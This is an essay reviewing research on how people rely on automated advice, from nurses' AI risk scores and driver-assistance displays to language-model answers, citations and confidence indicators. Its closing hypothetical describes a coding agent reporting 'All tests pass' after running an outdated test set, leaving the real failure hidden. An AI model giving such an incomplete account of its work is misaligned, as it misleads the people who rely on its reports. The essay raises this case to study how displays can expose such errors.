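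The nurse would then know that the rise made no difference to the prediction. That could be correct, for instance if the patient has been sitting up and walking around. But if the nurse can't think of a harmless reason for the rise, she has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. To calculate this line, the software only has to rerun the prediction with a different heart rate, so it doesn't need to detect its own error. The designer has to decide which changes to test, and recent departures from a patient's own baseline seem a reasonable start.

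It is unclear whether nurses would use such a line beside a solid red bar. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes reduced reliance on wrong output and sometimes increased it. The difference may depend partly on the kind of explanation and partly on the task, because people have more reason to study an explanation when a decision is difficult or the reward for getting it right is high.

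A counterfactual also depends on the readings being right. In *Humanistic Meaning-Making and Behavioral Governance in AI-Mediated Nursing Care*, Hsieh (2026) describes a hypothetical emergency patient whose heart monitor shows a fast rate. The nurse feels the pulse and finds it much slower. She reviews the waveform and the patient's medicines, then asks a specialist about the discrepancy. The fast rate turns out to be an artefact of the monitor, and the slow pulse is consistent with a glaucoma medicine that can slow the heart. Treating the patient for a fast heart rate could have caused harm.

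An explanation of how the monitor processed its signal would not have replaced checking the patient's pulse. A display could have made the independent evidence easier to compare, for example by showing the pulse rate from a finger sensor next to the rate from the heart's electrical signal, with the glaucoma medicine listed below. The participants in the Ohio State experiment worked from a screen and could not feel a patient's pulse, so a nurse who goes to the bedside might do better than they did. Hsieh worries that staff may gradually start looking at the risk score before the patient. He suggests treating recognising mismatches between the system's output and the patient's condition as a safety behaviour that hospitals can observe and study.

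### Information with and without a recommendation

If a prediction can overwhelm the evidence, a designer might leave it out and have the AI only organise the patient's data. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this idea for the first minutes of treating a seriously injured child, when a team must quickly decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

The researchers first surveyed 19 physicians, most of whom wanted the system to show the recommended treatment, the probability that the patient would need it, and the patient information behind the calculation. After interviewing nine physicians, the researchers designed two displays. One showed an AI summary of the patient's information, and the other added a recommendation. Then 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians from six health systems made decisions about 12 simulated patients in a limited time. They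 had no AI support for some patients, the summary for others, and the summary with a recommendation for the rest. The researchers simulated the AI to control its output, and they made some recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Summary and recommendation against no AI | More correct decisions with the AI |
| Summary alone against no AI | No significant difference |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | No significant difference |
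| Time taken | Neither kind of support increased it |

These results do not rule out that the summary helped as much as the recommendation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinicians made 140 decisions in each condition and were right in 70% without AI, 76% with the summary, and 82% with both the summary and the recommendation. The summary and the recommendation would each have added 6 points, but only the combined 12-point difference would be statistically significant. A larger study might find that the summary helps too.

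The experiment is evidence against leaving out recommendations as a general rule. It measured something different from the nursing study, so the two results need not conflict. Mastrianni and colleagues report an overall improvement with recommendations that were only occasionally wrong. The Ohio State figures would also show an overall improvement if most of the predictions had been good. With ten of twelve predictions as right as possible and two as wrong as possible, they imply an average gain of 32%. The trauma result therefore doesn't show that clinicians resisted the wrong recommendations, since they may have followed them and still done better overall.

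The timing also differed. In the trauma experiment, the recommendation appeared at the end of each case, after many clinicians had formed a view from the incoming information. Some used the summary to spot abnormal values and check their logic, then compared their decision with the recommendation. As with the flight planners, a recommendation may have less influence on what people look for if they see it after looking at the evidence.

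That order is hard to reproduce with a real patient, because information keeps arriving with no clear end. A recommendation in the second minute might use one blood pressure reading, while a recommendation in the tenth could also use the response to treatment and the results of a scan. The later recommendation is likely to be more accurate, but a child who is bleeding heavily may need a transfusion before then. Mastrianni and colleagues call this an accuracy-time trade-off and consider it a barrier to using such recommendations.

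More time does not reliably correct a bad first impression, either. They cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people saw a risk prediction at the start and moved further away from wrong ones when they had longer to think. In another, by Cao and others, people made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and extra time made them more willing to adopt it. In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed close to whatever came first. Other studies have delayed the AI's answer or asked for a provisional decision before showing it, which can reduce acceptance of good and bad advice alike. Like the fainter red bar, these methods change how much people use the AI but don't necessarily help them judge its advice.

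Overall, the clinicians preferred having the recommendation, but they disagreed sharply about it. Some liked being able to check their decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance or could bias them. The person or system that writes a summary also decides what to leave out, so Mastrianni and colleagues advise designers to help people question the AI's summary as well as its conclusions.

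### Testing people and the machine together

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude from the nursing experiment that anyone who wants to use AI in a safety-critical setting should, at a minimum, measure how people perform with it and include cases where the AI is good, mediocre and poor. They call their method joint activity testing and have used it since 2020. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing* describes a 2021 conference poster on the method's use in four domains.

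Separate tests of the person and the machine can give a very misleading forecast. In the earlier illustration, the nurse rates an emergency at 7 without help. If she and the machine covered for each other perfectly, the pair would always do as well as the better of the two. If she settles halfway, the outcome is quite different:

| Quality of the prediction | Prediction on her scale | If the better judgement always won | If she settles halfway |
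|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Mediocre | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Poor | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The mediocre prediction does damage too, although a figure near 50% looks harmless. A test that used only very good and very bad predictions would miss this damage. Mediocre performance is also likely in practice. Scientific American reports that hospitals across the United States adopted a sepsis predictor from the software company Epic, and that later evaluations found it much less accurate than its marketing had claimed. Epic says that the predictor improved patients' outcomes in clinical studies and that a second version works better. Both findings could be true, because a predictor can improve outcomes on average while its errors mislead staff about particular patients.

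In joint activity testing, evaluators choose cases that range from easy to hard for the person and the machine together, then plot their joint performance as the cases get harder. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* says these graphs reveal brittleness and show how a team trades accuracy against efficiency. A gradual decline would suggest that people are compensating for the machine as it gets worse, while a sudden drop would suggest that they are following it.

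Evaluators have to deliberately choose cases where the predictor does poorly. If a predictor badly misleads people about one patient in fifty and each participant sees ten patients at random, about 82% of participants will never see a misleading prediction. Evaluators can choose from historical cases because the outcomes are already known, as they were in the nursing experiment. But a high proportion of failures may make participants more alert, so the test could make them look better at catching errors than they would be after months of mostly correct predictions. Historical cases also leave out failures that have not happened yet.

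Ohio State University, which offers the method for licensing, says it allows predictions beyond the tested conditions. Morey, Rayo and Woods are more cautious in AI Frontiers. They say that no test before deployment can cover the full variety of real situations, and that fixing each discovered fault will not make a system safe, partly because fixes can introduce new faults. They want evaluations to focus on whether professionals can recognise and recover from unexpected failures. They admit that their method is slow and expensive compared with an automated test of the algorithm, and are building software and a step-by-step guide to make it cheaper.

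The method could also settle some of the design questions that the nursing experiment left open. Researchers could show nurses the same patients with the solid red bar, with the percentage in small grey type, and with a line showing which changes in the patient made no difference to the prediction. If the small type reduced the gains from good predictions as much as the losses from misleading ones, it would only have made the nurses pay less attention to the AI. If a display reduced the losses but kept most of the gains, it would have helped them tell good predictions from misleading ones.

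## Driver assistance: showing sensor limits and uncertainty

A driver may have only two seconds to notice that an assistance system has missed something and to act, whereas the nurses in the Ohio State experiment could study a patient's data before giving a rating. Adaptive cruise control, the most familiar of these systems, keeps a set speed on an open road and brakes to keep its distance from a slower vehicle. More advanced systems also steer. With both kinds, the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system reaches its limits.

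Many drivers don't know the limits of their car's sensors. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, studied early adopters of adaptive cruise control, only two participants understood that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, cite a 1995 experiment in which drivers approached a stationary queue and failed to intervene because they believed the cruise control would deal with it.

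A car can warn the driver when it detects a failure, display an estimate of its uncertainty, or continuously show what it senses and how near it is to its limits. The choice matters most when the car has a fault its software has not detected.

### A muddy camera

Suppose a lorry throws mud over the front camera of a car travelling at 100 km/h on a clear day. The software treats the covered part of the image as empty road, so it misses a broken-down van 200 metres ahead in the same lane. The driver can see the van through a clean windscreen.

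| What the car shows | If the software detects the mud | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A failure warning | "Camera blocked, take over" | Nothing |
| Its confidence | Confidence falls | Confidence may stay high |
| A picture of the vehicles detected | A grey area where the camera is blocked | An empty lane, where the driver can see a van |

The warning depends entirely on the software detecting the fault. The confidence display depends slightly less on that detection, because a smeared image might lower the confidence even if nobody wrote a test for mud. But the system computes its confidence from the same image it misread, and a learned system can be very confident about inputs unlike its training data. Only the picture is sure to contain a sign of the error, because the driver can compare it with the road.

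The picture would work better for the muddy car in the earlier example. That car detected obstacles on a clear road, and an extra obstacle on the screen is easier to notice than a missing van.

The picture could save a short but useful amount of time. The cruise control that Seppelt and Lee studied could brake at no more than 0.28 g, so at 100 km/h it would have to start braking about 140 metres before the van. A driver who brakes hard, at 0.8 g, needs about 49 metres. If she waits to see whether the car slows down, she has 91 metres, or 3.3 seconds, to realise that it isn't and press the brake. If the picture normally includes vehicles from 200 metres away, it would show the error about two seconds sooner.

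### Drawing the limits of cruise control

Seppelt and Lee used the ecological method, described earlier for control rooms, to draw the relation between the driver's car and the vehicle ahead as a single yellow shape. Suppose the driver is travelling at 25 metres a second, first at the same speed as the vehicle ahead and then 5 metres a second faster:

| Feature of the shape | What it encodes | 37.5 m gap, equal speeds | 25 m gap, closing at 5 m/s |
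|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | Headway, which is the gap divided by the driver's speed | 1.5 seconds | 1 second, so the shape is lower |
| Width | Closing speed | Zero, so the shape is narrow | 5 m/s, so the shape is wider |
| Height | The inverse of the time to collision | The minimum | Collision in 5 seconds, so the shape is taller |

As the cars get closer, the shape moves down and grows, much as an approaching object does. It is a downward-pointing triangle, like a "give way" sign, when the driver is closing in or keeping pace, and a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead is pulling away. One dashed line marks a headway of about 1.5 seconds. Other dashed lines mark where the cruise control reaches its 0.28 g braking limit, so the driver can see the shape approaching that limit.

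Twenty-four people tested the system in a driving simulator, some with the display and some without. Each made four 20-minute drives, and in two of them they could turn the cruise control on and off. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked at about 0.9 g, more than three times the cruise control's braking limit. In rain, the radar sometimes lost the vehicle ahead for up to 5.3 seconds, and the car sped up towards 55 mph.

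In traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. Drivers with it reacted faster, whatever the severity, and braked while they still had a headway of about 1.5 seconds. They also braked more often during failures and had no collisions, compared with five in the other group. The collision figures are weaker evidence than they look, because if the display had no effect and the groups were equal in size, all five collisions would fall in the group without it about 1 time in 32, and more often if one driver had several.

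When the cruise control was working properly, drivers with and without the display both used it about two thirds of the time, so the display did not discourage its use. The researchers concluded that drivers with the display relied on the cruise control more appropriately, partly because they were more likely to switch it off before the worst braking events. Drivers with the display made eight of the ten such early interventions in traffic. Across rain and traffic, however, the display group made 38 interventions that the researchers classed as safe and the other group made 27, which is not a significant difference.

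In rain, the display brought no clear benefit when the radar failed. Drivers tended not to use the cruise control in rain, so they experienced few failures, but the display could also mislead them. The shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, and it froze when the radar lost the vehicle ahead. Both changes were signs of unreliability, but a frozen shape looks like a vehicle at a steady distance, when in fact the gap was shrinking. Seppelt and Lee think the fading also made the freeze harder to see.

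In the worst of the rain, drivers could see only 10 metres, so they could not see a vehicle 1.5 seconds ahead, which at 55 mph is about 37 metres away. They could no longer check the display against their own view of the road, which is what makes a live picture useful. In traffic, however, the radar worked and only the brakes were inadequate, so the display showed the problem correctly.

The experiment may overstate or understate the benefit on real roads. A drive had up to 44 failures, or one for every 16 seconds of heavy traffic or rain, which probably kept people alert. The display might help more where failures are rare and drivers have become complacent, as Seppelt and Lee suggest, but complacent drivers may also stop looking at it.

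The comparison group had no display, so this experiment could not show that continuous information is better than a warning. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) made that comparison as part of a study with 48 drivers. Drivers with continuous information relied on the cruise control more appropriately than those with only warnings, acted more often before a failure became urgent, and understood the system better. A further experiment compared visual, sound and combined displays, and the combined display did best.

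The researchers conclude that cars should inform drivers instead of merely alerting them, but a car can do both. The continuous display helps a driver who is following what the system does, and an alert may still reach a driver who isn't.

### Showing uncertainty

An uncertainty display is simpler to read than a picture of the traffic. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested an uncertainty symbol in a simulated highly automated car while drivers did other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol kept a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also knew more about how the automation could fail, yet trusted it more, perhaps because they could tell when to rely on it.

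Helldin and others (2013) used a finer scale of seven bars in the instrument cluster. Drivers with the bars took over faster than those without them, and could also spend longer on other tasks. Both benefits would make sense if drivers watched the road when the bars were low and looked away when they were high. But relying on the bars this way is safe only if the confidence estimate falls when the system is wrong.

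Suppose a driver without the confidence bars catches 70% of the system's failures. With the bars, she catches 95% of the failures that come with low confidence, because she is watching the road, but only 30% of those that come with high confidence, because she is reading a message. If confidence is low in 80% of failures, she catches 82% of them overall, up from 70%. If it is low in only half, she catches 62.5% and would be safer without the bars. In this example, the display helps only if confidence is low in more than about 62% of failures.

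In *Feeling Uncertain*, a master's thesis at Delft, Driessen (2019) tested a belt with 16 vibrating motors on fourteen drivers in a simulator. When a vehicle was less than nine seconds from a collision, the belt vibrated on that vehicle's side, and the vibration grew stronger as the time to collision decreased. If the system could not determine which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the directions of both lanes.

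The drivers were asked to keep to 120 km/h in fog that limited their view to 33 metres, or one second of travel. The main test was how they responded to vehicles ahead travelling at 80 km/h. Since the gap closes at 40 km/h, they would hit a vehicle 33 metres ahead in about three seconds if they didn't slow down or steer away.

| What the belt did in the fog | Roughly when it started | Average minimum time to collision |
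|---|---|---|
| Gave the exact lane, but only within 33 metres | 3 seconds before a collision | 1.24 seconds |
| Swept across both lanes, then gave the exact lane within 33 metres | 9 seconds | 2.59 seconds |
| Gave the exact lane at any distance | 9 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

The sweeping signal doubled the margin, but it also started six seconds earlier than the exact signal alone, so much of the improvement may have come from the earlier notice. The result supports alerting drivers to a vehicle before its position is certain, but it does not show what drivers gain from seeing a confidence level on information they would have received anyway.

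The system in this experiment also always identified what information it was missing, because its uncertainty came from a rule that hid the lane of any vehicle more than 33 metres away. The experimenter told the drivers about this limitation before each drive. A real system with a muddy sensor might show an exact lane that is wrong.

On a scale from −2 to 2, drivers rated the usefulness of the sweeping signal at 1.37 in fog but only 0.16 in rain, when they could see the traffic for themselves. One driver said they would like to have the belt but would "probably be tempted to drive faster", which could use up the extra margin.

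### Pictures of what the car has detected

Some cars show the surrounding traffic on a screen, with a symbol for each vehicle or pedestrian the system has detected. Polestar's *Display view for adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist* describes a much simpler version, in which a car symbol appears when the system is regulating the gap to a vehicle ahead. A driver who approaches a stationary queue and sees no symbol has a reason to brake, even if nobody told her that the system might not detect stopped vehicles.

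*Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* compares three displays for a cruise control that works in stop-and-go traffic. All three show the system's mode, but only a radar-style view also shows the position of the vehicle the system has detected. Drivers had to notice when the system had acquired a new vehicle, which is easier than noticing when it has missed one.

More recent work often measures how people feel about such pictures. In a 2025 study, Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of real drives twice a day for three days. The videos visualised the pedestrians and vehicles the car had detected, its predictions of what the pedestrians would do, and its uncertainty. The researchers measured perceived safety, trust and mental workload. These measures matter if people are to accept automated cars, but they don't show whether anyone would notice a pedestrian the car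 had missed. A direct test would leave one pedestrian unmarked and count how many viewers noticed before the car reached him.

Where the picture appears probably matters too. If the symbols lie over the view of the road, a driver looking at a pedestrian can see that the symbol is missing. If they are on a separate screen, the driver has to remember one view while looking at the other.

In the muddy-camera example, if the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and 49 metres to brake, she has about four seconds after the van should have appeared on the screen to notice that it is missing. If she glances at the screen every ten seconds, she has about a 40% chance of looking during those four seconds, and she still has to notice that the van isn't there. To be sure of looking in time, she would have to glance at the screen every four seconds. If each glance took one second, she would spend a quarter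 of the drive not looking at the road.

The picture is still useful because a driver can check it selectively. She doesn't need it on an empty road, but if she sees a van stopped ahead and wonders whether the car will brake, she can find out with one glance at the screen. If she has any doubt, though, braking is safer than looking at the screen.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras, and a degradation detection system is supposed to alert the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. In the crashes that the US regulator NHTSA (2026) reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In March 2026 the agency opened an engineering analysis of whether the system can detect the problem and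 alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine such incidents, including one in which a pedestrian died. Tesla later updated the degradation detection, but the update would have affected only three of the nine. Jalopnik also quotes NHTSA as saying that in further crashes in Tesla's records, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

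NHTSA's published findings cover the alerts but not the picture of surrounding traffic on the car's screen. A vehicle that FSD never detected would presumably have been missing from that picture, so a driver could in principle have noticed the error without an alert by comparing the screen with the road. Mud on a camera leaves the driver's view clear, but low sun, fog and dust can affect her eyes and the cameras together, so she may have been unable to check what the cameras missed.

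Radar could supply independent evidence in those conditions, but FSD stopped using it in 2021. Radar can also pick up misleading reflections, and its readings help only if the software or the driver can use them. Driessen's results show the potential benefit, because drivers in fog had the widest margins when fog did not affect the system's sensors.

Drivers also have to notice an alert once it appears. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* reports that NHTSA has asked Tesla to justify changing its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the sound. The request is part of a wider set of questions in NHTSA's July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A silent yellow alert is less annoying when the degradation is harmless, but a driver who is rightly watching the road may not see it. NHTSA's engineering analysis does not mean it has decided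 on a recall, and may yet show that the change made little difference.

### Two seconds or two minutes

Jalaeian and colleagues write that a display has to keep pace with the work, and that people who must respond quickly have to detect its patterns even faster. Suppose low sun hides the broken-down van until it is 90 metres away. At 100 km/h the driver needs 49 metres to brake, so she has about 1.5 seconds to see the van, decide and move her foot. A one-second glance at a screen would use most of that time. A picture or confidence bar would not help her then, but automatic braking might if the car had detected the van.

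Displays that drivers have to read must therefore help earlier, and they compete with the road for attention. Kunze (2017) points out in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience* that drivers have to glance regularly at the instrument cluster to notice changes in displayed uncertainty, so they may miss some. Experiments have also found that visual uncertainty displays add to drivers' workload and interfere with other tasks. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tried giving a separate uncertainty for each of the car's functions. This helped less experienced drivers most, but the added workload limited the benefit.

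In Seppelt and Lee's first experiment, drivers with the shape on the dashboard answered spoken questions about restaurants faster than those without it, and no less accurately, so the display did not seem to overload them. But listening to questions leaves the eyes free, so the result may not apply to a driver who is reading a phone and also has to watch the road and the display.

One response is to move the cue to where the driver is looking. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three designs for a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's forward view. The designs are meant to guide her gaze back to the road while she does something else on the display. Another response is to use sound or touch, which she can notice wherever she is looking. Driessen's belt drew drivers' eyes towards the mirrors when a vehicle approached from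 behind in the fog.

A display can also teach drivers about a limit before they need to know it. Itoh (2008), in *Deceleration Meter for Enhancing Driver Situation Awareness*, proposes a meter that shows the strongest braking of the last several seconds. After the cruise control brakes fairly hard, the driver can see from the meter how close the braking came to its limit. Reading the meter doesn't delay her response, because she does it after the danger has passed. She may then brake sooner the next time.

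The same approach could help with glare. The car could record the distance at which its cameras first detect other vehicles and compare it with its stopping distance. At 100 km/h, the screen might read "Detecting vehicles from 60 m. Stopping distance 90 m." Long before she met the van, the driver could then slow to about 75 km/h, at which she could stop within 60 m. The software could calculate the detection distance without recognising glare, mud or fog. But it would need other vehicles to measure, so the displayed distance could be out of date on an empty road. The distance also wouldn't account for vehicles that the cameras never detected.

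## Language-model assistants and agents

A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue any text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT use one to answer questions. The person asking often can't check the answer against the facts, as a driver can check a car's display against the road, because she asked about something she didn't know. An agent also acts on the model's output by reading files, running commands and sending messages, sometimes for hours before a person looks at the results.

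### A picture of the world made of text

A language model's picture of the world comes from what it retained from training and from the text it has been given so far, including instructions, documents, the results of commands and its own earlier messages. This picture can be wrong in several ways:

| What the model takes to be true | What is true | What could reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|
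| A museum opens on Mondays | It stopped doing so last spring | The museum's own page, with its date |
| A time limit of "30" in a file means minutes | The program reads it as seconds | The line in the file, beside the program's manual |
| The agent has saved a report | The disk was full and the save failed | The file's size and the time it last changed |
| A database is a practice copy | Customers are using it | Orders arriving from outside |

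Text often doesn't show how old a statement is or where it came from. "The report is saved" looks the same whether a disk check confirmed it a second ago or the model wrote it an hour ago without checking. The sentence then becomes part of the model's input for the next step, so an error in it can carry forward. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* passed on their error in much the same way, by starting each watch from the position the previous watch had handed over.

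The model's explanation has the same weakness. If a person asks why the time limit is 30 minutes, the model writes its answer from text that already contains the misreading. The answer may be clear and well organised but still wrong, because a model can write fluently about a file it has misread.

### What people notice in a confident answer

People who read only a model's answer do little better than chance at telling whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave 301 people 40 answers each from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing.

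The models' internal confidence did much better, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78, so the models contained information that their explanations did not convey. For multiple-choice questions, this confidence was the probability the model assigned to the answer it chose.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across all three models, the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A", not a meaningful difference.

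Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". They then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that expresses its doubts accurately. People's estimates improved, but their own answers did not, because most participants lacked the expertise to find a better answer even when they knew the model's was doubtful.

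A display could show the system's confidence as a percentage, but the percentage may be miscalibrated. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 252 people were asked whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The advice they received came from a set of prepared answers, not a language model, and was right 70% of the time. For a third of the people in each experiment, the confidence stated with the advice averaged 80%.

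| With the overconfident adviser | No feedback | Told about the overconfidence, with feedback in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Rate of following wrong advice | 41% | 32% |
| Rate of rejecting right advice | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the adviser | 7 points | 8 points |

People gained about 12 points with a well-calibrated adviser in both experiments. Those who learned that the adviser was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so they were no better off. This makes sense because a person who knows that the adviser's confidence is 10 points too high on average still can't tell which answers are wrong.

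Few people recognised the problem unaided, which is not surprising. An adviser that was right 80% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer of the ten practice cases right. Ten cases could not reliably reveal the exaggeration even with full feedback, and the first group had no feedback. The 74% in the second group had mostly remembered what the researchers told them.

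In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. Half of the possible answers were wrong. The wrong physics answer multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing by it, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

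On average, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who saw a right answer would give a higher rating than one who saw a wrong answer only about 55% of the time. The figure is low partly because some people rate everything generously, but there is no sign here that people had become better at spotting errors since the earlier experiments.

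Some screenshots contained a confidence indicator, such as a label or a percentage. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating slightly, from 3.62 to 3.77, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Because right and wrong answers could each carry either level of confidence, the experiment cannot show whether an accurate indicator would help people.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. If a designer prints "85%" without saying what it measures, the number may lead users to trust answers they should check.

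Calibration alone would not solve the problem, either. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that models' confidence usually separates right from wrong factual answers with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. In its example, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least certain answers must discard over half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, fewer than 40 would remain, about two of them wrong.

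### Explanations that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Whether the explanation faithfully describes how the machine reached the answer is largely irrelevant for this purpose. In the paper's main example, a program says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must trust the program or solve the maze herself. If the program draws the route, she can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall.

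A drawn route works as an explanation because checking a route takes much less effort than finding one. Fok and Weld compare this difference in effort to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the program's proof has failed, but another route may still exist.

Many explanations only show which inputs influenced the answer. Highlighting the words that led a program to call a review fake does not let anyone verify that the review is fake. The annotations that failed to protect the Ohio State nurses were probably of this kind, since they marked relevant data but did not establish what would happen to the patient.

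Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies and examine whether the person and the machine together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judge that the machine's explanation let people verify its answer. It did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did as well with the machine's confidence score as with the explanation.

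The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and the classification requires judgement. For example, they classify written arguments about a long document as unverifiable in one study, but interactive arguments about a similar task as verifiable in another. Both classifications may be right, but a stronger test would have someone classify the explanations before the experiment.

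### Retrieved passages against a written justification

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. In the experiment, 162 people saw tables of facts that a language model had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry's words, and the rest saw a language model's explanation of the entry.

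| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 91% | 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 81% | 98% | 40% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.)

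The last column fits the verifiability argument well. Someone who reads "the study took place in Scotland" in the article can reject the entry "Canada". Readers of the explanation had only its claim that Canada was right, without the article to check it against. They still felt as sure of their judgements as the other groups did.

Overall, though, the difference in correct judgements between the three groups was not statistically significant. People with explanations missed most of the errors but partly made up for it by accepting nearly all the correct entries. If only 5% of the entries had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way, 95% of judgements would have been correct with explanations and 90% with the full article. The high average with explanations would have hidden the missed errors, as with the predictions shown to nurses.

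The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every entry, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected anyway. They also told participants that "a different AI" would check the answers, when the same model had produced both the entries and the explanations. An assistant that defends its own answer similarly appears to offer a second opinion, unless the display makes clear that the answer and the defense came from one model.

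The paragraphs worked less well for entries that summarised or listed several things. People with the full article judged these entries significantly more accurately than people with explanations, and people with the paragraphs seemed to fall in between. A finding spread across an article may not fit in three paragraphs. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professional researchers might check more carefully.

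### Sources that nobody opens

Many chatbots link their answers to web pages, which should let people check them. In a user study of several such systems, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

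In the survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95% of 1,000 users said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 said they always did. Users often decide whether to check an answer by how it looks. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one user says, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This approach misses errors that are plausible and well written.

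Someone who does look at the citations may find them misleading. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examines real questions put to ten models and scores whether each cited source suits the question's purpose, is a suitable kind of source, and is represented faithfully in the answer. It reports that up to 90% of users meet at least one structurally misleading citation. Because one such citation is enough for a user to be counted, this figure can be high even if most citations are sound. If a user sees ten citations and each has an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance of meeting at least one is 89%.

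The effort of checking explains some of this. Opening a page and finding the relevant sentence may take a minute, while reading a quoted passage beside the answer takes a few seconds. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence opened inside the answer. They also cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, although some overreliance remained.

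A display can also direct people to the answers that most need checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty marks on the whole answer, on the individual relations it states, and on single tokens, which are words or parts of words. With marks on the whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. With marks on relations, they reported doing so for 34% and 16%. With marks on tokens or no marks at all, the rates for wrong and right answers did not differ significantly.

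The marks on relations may have worked because they pointed to something a person could look up, such as whether one drug interacts with another. A doubtful syllable doesn't suggest a search in the same way. Even so, people ran no web search for about two thirds of the wrong answers with these marks. The marks also depend on the model's uncertainty, so they don't help with mistakes the model makes confidently.

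### "All tests pass"

Code seems easy to verify because a programmer can run it. Suppose an online shop applies a 10% discount twice, so a £100 coat costs £81 instead of £90, and a programmer asks an agent to fix this. The shop's code comes with tests, small programs that check whether it gives the right results. At 13:40 a colleague adds three tests, including one for a basket with two coats. The agent changes the code at 14:02 and runs the tests at 14:05, but it uses a copy from Monday that lacks the three new tests.

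The agent then reports, "All tests pass. The discount now applies once." The first sentence is true of Monday's tests, but the two-coat basket fails under the new ones. If the screen shows only the summary, nothing on it looks wrong. Asking the agent whether it is sure will probably not help, because the model would answer from the same test results.

A fuller screen could show this:

| Item | What the screen shows |
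|---|---|
| Agent's summary | All tests pass |
| Files changed | discount.py, today 14:02 |
| Version of the code tested | Today 14:02 |
| Version of the tests used | Monday 16:10 (newest: today 13:40) |
| Raw result | 212 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped (newest version has 215 tests) |
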